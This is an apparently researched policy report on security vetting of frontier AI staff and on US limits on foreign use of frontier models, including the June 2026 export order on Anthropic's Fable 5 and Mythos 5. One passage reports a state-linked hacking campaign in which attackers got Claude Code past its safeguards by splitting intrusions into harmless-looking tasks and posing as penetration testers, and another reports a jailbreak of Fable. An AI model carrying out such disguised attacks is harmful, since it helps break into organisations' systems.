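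Vetting alerts help only if someone acts on them. Auditors found lapses at about 20 airports, where some workers kept active security badges for months despite disqualifying notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). An inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Their department disputed this, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

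### Clearing the company

A company needs its own clearance before its employees can see classified information at work. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for government work. The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. Its senior manager and two security officers, one of them responsible for insider threats, must hold personal clearances, and both security officers must be American citizens.

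Officials also examine whether foreign owners could influence the company. Frontier developers have taken money from Gulf state funds, but a small stake without control does not necessarily prevent a clearance. DCSA aims to finish 90 per cent of its reviews of companies and their foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a complete file, but its vetting of Anthropic took 18 months.

A company's clearance does not extend to its staff. A developer with a classified contract may have a small cleared team, while the researchers who train its models have no clearances.

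### Why most AI staff cannot get one

American officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. They normally can't classify a private developer's model weights and algorithmic secrets, however much damage their theft might do. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret no matter who discovers it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. Most of a developer's researchers therefore handle no classified information, so an agency has no basis for sponsoring them for clearances.

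Non-citizens, including permanent residents, do not qualify for clearances, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The agency can give them a "limited access authorization", but only for one project and up to the Secret level, and it cancels the authorization when the project ends.

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the legal research institute LawAI found that limiting clearances to citizens would keep many of the country's AI experts from helping the government in a national security crisis. The rules on drug use could also exclude or discourage people from Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. LawAI suggests vetting a reserve of experts in advance and reviewing fewer years of past drug use. These changes would help agencies borrow experts, but would not give a developer a way to check everyone who works on its models.

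### Technology control plans

Aircraft makers, chip companies and universities have long employed foreigners around technology they may not freely export. They do this through technology control plans, written rules that set out who on staff may access controlled technology and how the employer enforces those limits. The US Commerce Department expects a plan to include management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

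In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel, who write about AI export controls, proposed in Just Security that frontier developers adopt such plans. Their main idea is to match each check to the damage a person could do with their access.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, without access to controlled information | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people |
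| Query unreleased models, or test models for help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of substantive contacts with countries of concern |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, an assessment based on SEAD-4 and continuous vetting |

American arms-export rules use the term "substantive contacts" for regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other behaviour that suggests a person might pass technology on. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from certain transfers. An employee born in China who has few remaining ties there could therefore pass vetting, while an American with a hidden business partner in Shenzhen might not.

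AI developers also have to log more than who opens which file. An aircraft maker can record who opened a drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs would discourage misuse and give the company evidence if it had to report a violation. They would also contain some of its models' most dangerous answers, so the company would have to guard the logs as closely as the models.

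Vetting does not remove the need for an export licence, because the deemed-export rule applies even to a foreign person who has passed every check. Citizens of partner countries qualify for exceptions for some technology, but citizens of China have no comparable exception. The employer must apply separately for each person and enclose a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide.

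The arms-export rules are stricter still, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A developer may not know in advance whether a model's answer will count as arms technology. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping Chinese citizens out of tests designed to draw out information about weapons, but letting them use the models for other work.

Export law is only a rough guide to the risk of spying. It does not count a Chinese citizen with an American green card as a foreign person, so no licence is needed, even though Beijing can still put pressure on any relatives in China. The proposed tiers also miss some risks because they focus on weights and controlled information. A researcher who knows an unpublished training method, but never handles weights or tests models for weapons knowledge, could need only the lightest check. To protect algorithmic secrets,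 a developer would have to put more researchers in the higher tiers.

### California's law on background reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. An employer that pays an outside company to investigate someone's character or way of life must tell that person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Someone who sues individually over a violation can claim at least $10,000.

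Showing applicants their vetting reports creates a problem for counterintelligence. If a report says that an applicant's former colleague works for a Chinese military laboratory, it may reveal how the investigators found out, and a real spy would learn what had aroused suspicion. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such an assessment should not be "shared with the employment candidate". According to Lyons, the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

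The law waives the notice when an employer already suspects an existing employee of wrongdoing, so the requirement is mainly an obstacle to routine checks on applicants and on employees who have done nothing suspicious.

Khawam and Schnabel propose two ways to avoid showing applicants sensitive findings from their background investigations. The government could investigate and keep those findings, giving the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the California procedures for a defined list of sensitive AI jobs. Both would protect sources, but an applicant whom investigators had confused with somebody else would no longer see the mistake.

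### What companies do now

Developers have built up their own security staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs that Ma reports. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures show that the companies take the threat more seriously, but they don't measure how many spies the companies have found.

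Some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies hold "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff, according to Constantin. The company says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats. It has not published which employees get which checks. It largely cannot use lie detectors, because federal law bars most private employers from using them on staff.

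OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to restrict access to parts of its offices, and separates public meeting rooms from private ones. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff on the project that became the o1 model had to check that a colleague was also "in the tent" before discussing it in shared areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

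These barriers limit what any one employee can learn, whether or not anyone suspects that employee. They also keep researchers from hearing ideas from colleagues that could solve their own problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion within the site because the physicists needed each other's ideas.

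### Two spies among 2,000 employees

Spies are rare, which makes even a good screening test hard to use. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies. Its screen catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.6 spies and 99.9 innocent people. The chance that a flagged employee is a spy is

P = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

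If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and a screen catches 80 per cent of spies but also flags 5 per cent of innocent people, then about one in 63 of the employees it flags (1.6 per cent) is a spy. If the staff includes two spies, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them passes.

In 2003 the US National Research Council gave an example of lie detector screening among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. For half its flags to be right, a background check that caught as many spies could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,250. No background check is known to be that accurate.

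A company can check the flagged people again. If the second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 1.3 spies and five innocent people remain flagged, so roughly one in five is a spy. But the two checks together catch only 64 per cent of spies. In practice their mistakes are likely to be related, because an agent with a well-prepared story may fool both investigators, and an honest employee with a brother in the Chinese army will worry both.

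Suppose the company lets only 40 of its 2,000 employees copy the model weights. If the spies were spread randomly through the staff, the average number of spies with access would fall from two to 0.04, a cut of 98 per cent. Screening all 2,000 employees and removing access from everyone flagged would cut it by 80 per cent, but about 100 innocent people would also lose access. The real benefit of limiting access would be smaller, since spies try to get these jobs. The company should therefore also screen the 40. It would wrongly flag about two of them, few enough to investigate carefully.

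Requiring two people to approve every copy also helps, because a lone spy then has to deceive or recruit a colleague, though that may not be difficult. While Linwei Ding was in China, one of his colleagues at Google scanned his badge for him.

Access limits are a less practical way to protect algorithmic secrets, because cutting the number of researchers who know a training method from hundreds to 40 could slow the research badly. Vetting therefore matters most for people who must know valuable secrets to do their jobs.

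### Klaus Fuchs and later insiders

The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs passed several security checks, although Britain's security service, MI5, had been told that he was a communist. He had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol reported his politics to the local police. When Fuchs joined the British bomb project in 1941, MI5 discounted the report because it came from the Nazi government, and officials decided that they needed a good physicist. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year.

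Fuchs became a British subject in 1942 and went to the United States at the end of 1943. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable and did not investigate him themselves. After the war some MI5 officers became suspicious, but months of surveillance turned up nothing and MI5 cleared him again. Decrypted Soviet messages exposed him in 1949, and he confessed the following January.

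An adjudicator following SEAD-4 would probably have refused him, because its rules count doubts against the applicant. The investigators had the crucial fact, but their superiors misjudged it. However, a rule strict enough to exclude every refugee with a doubtful past would also have done harm. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 first worked out that a small amount of uranium could make a bomb, were also refugees from the Nazis. British officials had kept them out of secret radar research because they were not British.

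Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos spy, would have been much harder to screen out. He was a New Yorker who graduated from Harvard at 18 and offered secrets to Soviet officials on his own initiative at 19. Decrypted messages identified him, but the government never prosecuted him. Late in life he came close to admitting that he had spied.

Clearances have failed since then too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Today's guidelines list unexplained wealth as a warning sign, but the CIA had evidence of Ames's wealth for years before it understood what that evidence meant.

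The cases at technology companies also suggest that monitoring after hiring is more useful than vetting before it. Google hired Ding three years before his first known upload, so a check in 2019 would probably have found little beyond his Chinese nationality and contacts. A check in 2023 could have found his long stay in China and the company he had founded there. Ahmad Abouammo already worked at Twitter when a Saudi official began to pay him. Some of the money went through a relative's bank account in Lebanon, so a search of his American credit record might have missed it.

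The unproven case against Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI is harder to learn from. A review might have found the Saudi contacts that prosecutors describe, but many honest Saudis also have well-connected relatives.

Checks before hiring work best against impostors. A North Korean applicant using a stolen identity, for example, would struggle to attend an interview in San Francisco and give fingerprints.

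### Proposals, from voluntary help to exclusion

The mildest policy is already in place, as NSPM-11 promises voluntary help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel want officials also to publish a framework setting out which employees need checks or licences, so that developers do not have to guess from letters to individual companies.

Contracts can make some requirements compulsory. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, including protection against insider threats. This gives the government influence only over developers that want military business.

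Competition may weaken purely voluntary vetting, as RAND warns it may weaken companies' security commitments in general. A developer that makes researchers wait months for approval could lose them to a rival that does not. If the US government took responsibility for developers' security, as Feldman and colleagues want, it would be hard to leave vetting to each company.

The US government already requires checks on some private workers who never see classified information. Before someone can work unescorted in the sensitive parts of a nuclear power plant, the operator must obtain an FBI criminal record check and a psychological assessment. The FBI also screens scientists who handle the most dangerous germs. Congress could require similar checks for people who can copy the weights of the strongest models, without having to classify the models. Permanent residents could be eligible.

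In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that security against determined states would eventually require clearances for all staff, including researchers, along with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. These measures would turn a commercial developer into something close to a weapons laboratory. Under present rules, the clearance requirement would also exclude every researcher who is not an American citizen.

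Before the president's executive order in June, some officials discussed barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of the order. Republican senators want to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, but that ban would not apply to private companies.

### Discrimination, lost talent and leverage

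Critics fear that vetting for foreign influence will become vetting by ancestry. Senator Andy Kim has said that when he worked at the State Department, it barred him from working on Korea, where his parents were born, although he had not asked to work on it. The department stopped imposing new restrictions of this kind in 2023. SEAD-4 forbids discrimination by national origin. But people born in China are more likely to have parents there, so a neutral question about relatives abroad still affects them most.

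Khawam and Schnabel argue that vetting decisions should depend on a person's contacts and conduct. This is fairer than banning a nationality and legally safer for employers, since federal law restricts discrimination by national origin and, for many workers, by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The company had required permanent residents to show foreign passports, even though the export rule exempts them.

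Wrongly excluding someone can also help a rival state. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties, which he denied. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. After five years under partial house arrest he went to China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles. Broadly excluding foreign AI researchers could cause more such losses. Supporters of graded checks reply that only a few jobs would need the strictest checks, and that a researcher who fails one could still do other work. That reply is much weaker if protecting algorithmic secrets requires strict checks on hundreds of people.

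Mandatory clearances would also give the government power over individual researchers. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has largely kept judges from reviewing the merits of decisions to refuse or withdraw clearances. The Security Executive Agent states that the guidelines create no right to judicial review. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, who as a senior official had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the order did little damage to its business.

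A frontier developer would be far more exposed to government pressure if its entire research staff needed clearances. In a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, officials could stop the company's research by suspending researchers' clearances one by one. They could also silence a researcher who wanted to warn the public about a model.

Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the grounds for refusal and letting researchers appeal to a panel outside the agency. Keeping the final decision with the employer, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, would also help. But a company that wants government contracts may be reluctant to ignore an official recommendation, especially if it is not allowed to see the reasons.

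## Limits on who may use the strongest models

A foreign intelligence service can often use a model through an ordinary customer account, without recruiting anyone at the company that made it. Developers and governments therefore restrict who may use the strongest models. The widest restriction so far came in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

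### Spying with a customer account

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

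Anthropic published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check the attribution, and China's foreign ministry replied that China opposes hacking. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that the group had built its own software around a commercially available model. Closing the group's accounts cut off its access to the model, but the group kept the software and the people who wrote it.

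Google and OpenAI have mostly described more routine uses. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, largely to research targets, translate text and correct code. Iranian groups used them most. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had closed accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help designing tools to monitor social media. Both companies said AI was making such users faster but not giving them new abilities. Those judgements predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking.

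In November 2025 Google also described a program, used by Russian military hackers in Ukraine, that got commands from a language model while it ran. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, so no American frontier developer could have cut the hackers off. An intelligence service that loses its account with an American company can switch to such a model. The best Chinese open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tests, so even a perfect ban would set a hacking unit back by only months. That delay could still be useful, because defenders could use the stronger models to find and repair flaws first.

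### Company rules and how people get round them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They infer a customer's location from their internet address, phone number and payment card. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking traffic from unsupported countries to its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to query its models. Users in those countries can still route their traffic through a server elsewhere or buy access from a reseller, as the Chinese companies accused of copying Claude allegedly did. A Chinese intelligence officer working in Singapore appears to be an ordinary local customer. The bans also shut out people who pose no threat, such as Russian dissidents.

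Regional bans at first left Chinese companies free to buy access through offices abroad. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in an unsupported region such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A Chinese parent company can conceal its ownership by having a nominee hold the shares, and an intelligence officer with a false identity need not mention a company at all. The rule also excludes Chinese-owned companies that have no connection to the state, such as a games studio in Singapore.

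Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. In April 2025 OpenAI said organisations might have to show a government-issued identity document to use some of its future models through its API, and that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If Anthropic had applied such a rule to every account, the reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts would have needed a document for each. But an intelligence service that wants only one account can borrow a document or pay someone to pass the check. Honest customers also have to hand over sensitive records, and some people have no document the company accepts.

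Developers sometimes choose who can use their most dangerous models first. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, citing fears of disinformation, and Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Outsiders may still gain access through any partner's staff or suppliers. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had reached Mythos through an outside contractor's access. US officials also worried that Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Staged release also leaves out small organisations that need the model's help to find their own security flaws. RUSI adds that some security researchers with special access do not understand what kind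 of access they have.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework for early government access to models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA's director the task of deciding which models the framework covers, with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. The government gets 30 days of access before the developer releases a model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer may choose together with officials. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

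Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

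### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to stop exporting both models to any destination and to any foreign national, wherever that person was. According to iTnews, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

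Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign. The order covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and an internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its foreign employees also lost access.

The dispute was about a jailbreak for Fable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before Fable's release, testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that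 the government would halt nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is less likely to have complained maliciously. The government has not published its technical assessment, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the method was. The case is also hard to judge because programmers legitimately ask models to find and fix flaws every day, and attackers can exploit the same findings.

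On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos from the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor reported that the partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable remained under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

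Lutnick withdrew the order entirely on 30 June. He wrote that foreigners no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public record does not show how Anthropic resolved the original concern, or whether Fable became safer while offline.

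### Two legal grounds for a worldwide order

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by privately notifying a company (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). But the same section refers to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Unless officials had already identified models like Fable in that way, the provision was a weak basis for the order.

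The second power, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The regulations define such a user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces. That definition covers Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, but probably not China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency.

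Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But it calls the order's reach "without precedent" because officials used a power tied to particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person or organisation, whatever their country or purpose.

The best argument for such a broad order is that spies lie about where they are. If the government had restricted only Chinese and Russian customers, a hacker in either country's military could have used an account registered in Canada. But the regulation refers to "specific exports", and it is hard to describe all use of a model by all foreigners as specific. If the regulation allowed this order, it would also let officials require a worldwide licence for almost any online service that might help a spy.

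### Whether remote use is an export

Ordinary exports and deemed exports both involve handing over something, such as goods, software or technology. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers. The customer sends questions and receives answers, but does not receive the weights or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

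The Commerce Department had long told industry that such access was not an export. Companies relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions about rented computing, and on another from 2011. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the department held that a company could let foreigners use commercial software on an American server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce may have been treating an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time.

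Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they are meant for things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. A narrower argument is that if a model describes controlled weapons technology to a foreign user, that answer may itself be an export.

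Harvard Law Review finds this second argument a poor fit for the June order. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items they might produce. Answers a model has not yet given are only possible, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The argument better supports blocking particular answers than blocking a whole model.

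The government has a stronger case on Anthropic's foreign engineers than on its customers, because some engineers can access the model weights or source code. Officials would still have to show that the export rules control that material for the engineer's country.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would settle much of the dispute. It would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

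Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion employs developers in Canada and was building Fable into its products. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted online, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

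Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The government can now argue that the judge has nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes continue with a case if an agency could easily repeat what it did. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency. That is one reason to argue, as Legion did, that officials exceeded their legal authority. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export.

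### Kessler before Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. That rule applies to such letters in general and does not show how the government had identified the technology under section 4817.

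Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, assesses those risks.

Another member, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the June executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. The order creates no mandatory licence, but on Kessler's account a developer that ignores the voluntary process risks a compulsory letter under a different law.

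### Model weights and classification 4E091

The United States briefly had a published rule for the most advanced models, though it covered weights and not remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would need a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule included exceptions for companies from close allies.

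A common rule of thumb for the calculations used in training is

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was therefore about 30 times the amount used to train V3. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 of them would need about a month.

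This threshold was easy to state and check, but it measured the effort that went into training a model rather than what the model could do. A developer can distill a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability but might fall below the threshold. The June 2026 executive order instead relies on tests of hacking ability, which measure the danger more directly. But the tests are classified, so a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered.

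Most companies were due to comply with the January 2025 rule from 15 May that year. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release announcing the change legally counted as a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

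A developer no longer faces that worldwide licence requirement if it sends a closed model's weights to, for example, a subsidiary in Germany. Rules on American embargoes, companies on the Entity List, weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence can still apply, depending on who will receive the weights or what they will do with them. Officials can also still send a company an is-informed letter. These controls generally don't apply to open-weight models once their developers have published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights at that point and that officials have to look for other places to intervene.

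The November rule also narrowed the department's old position on remote access, but only for large amounts of computing power, so it leaves open whether a foreigner who queries a hosted model receives an export.

### Later releases and the allies' response

Other developers changed how they released models before the June dispute ended. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, says it did so at the government's request and called the arrangement a "short-term step". Axios reported that OpenAI thought such reviews were not sustainable.

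Much of what followed is secret. VandeHei's report that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" could refer to formal orders or to requests that companies felt unable to refuse. No second order like the one of 12 June is publicly known, but is-informed letters stay private unless someone discloses them. Stronger models have since reached ordinary customers. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the British institute's hardest test network, so the government has not treated strong hacking ability by itself as a reason to keep a model from foreigners.

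Allied governments objected more to their own dependence on the United States than to the American fear of spying. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated that Washington now decided what they could use. The shutdown had also cut off allied defenders who were using the models to find flaws. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, met Anthropic's chief executive during the G7 summit in Évian in mid-June, but RUSI found that the summit produced nothing conclusive on the order.

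RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computers that a country controls itself. The European Commission had just proposed measures to build up European AI infrastructure, and a group that included the arms makers BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a British frontier model. The June order probably did not cause these plans, because projects of that size take many months to prepare, but it may have made them look more urgent. Countries that cannot afford their own frontier model may turn to open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. If American restrictions push more countries to do the same, the restrictions could increase China's influence while denying Chinese spies only a few months' advantage.

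### A published rule or a private letter

When officials discover a problem with a particular model, a letter is faster than a published rule. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, while the January 2025 rule gave most companies four months to prepare and never took effect in practice. But a published rule can also work quickly once it is written, as the November 2026 chip rule did.

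Letters are much less predictable. After 12 June, other developers could not tell which jailbreaks would bring a similar order, and Anthropic's customers had no warning that a product they relied on might become unavailable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

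Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and demand documents about them. The Act sets out these powers publicly, so a developer can prepare for a demand and challenge it by citing the text. RUSI notes, though, that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator.

Keeping a restriction secret can improve security, because a published technical threshold shows foreign services what worries the government and lets developers design models to stay just below it. A confidential letter can address one flaw without making it public. In June most of that benefit was lost almost at once, because Anthropic had to explain to customers why two models were no longer available, and Reuters saw the letter within days. A letter to one company also does little good if its competitors' models have the same weakness,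 as Anthropic said they did.

Officials could publish the legal standard, the procedure and a route of appeal while keeping the test questions classified. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing group of temporary export classifications for items that officials want to control before they have written a permanent entry. These classifications normally lapse after a year unless extended, so officials would have to review them, whereas the June letter required no review. But officials could not use one to control a model that foreigners only query over the internet unless the courts or Congress accepted that such a query is an export.
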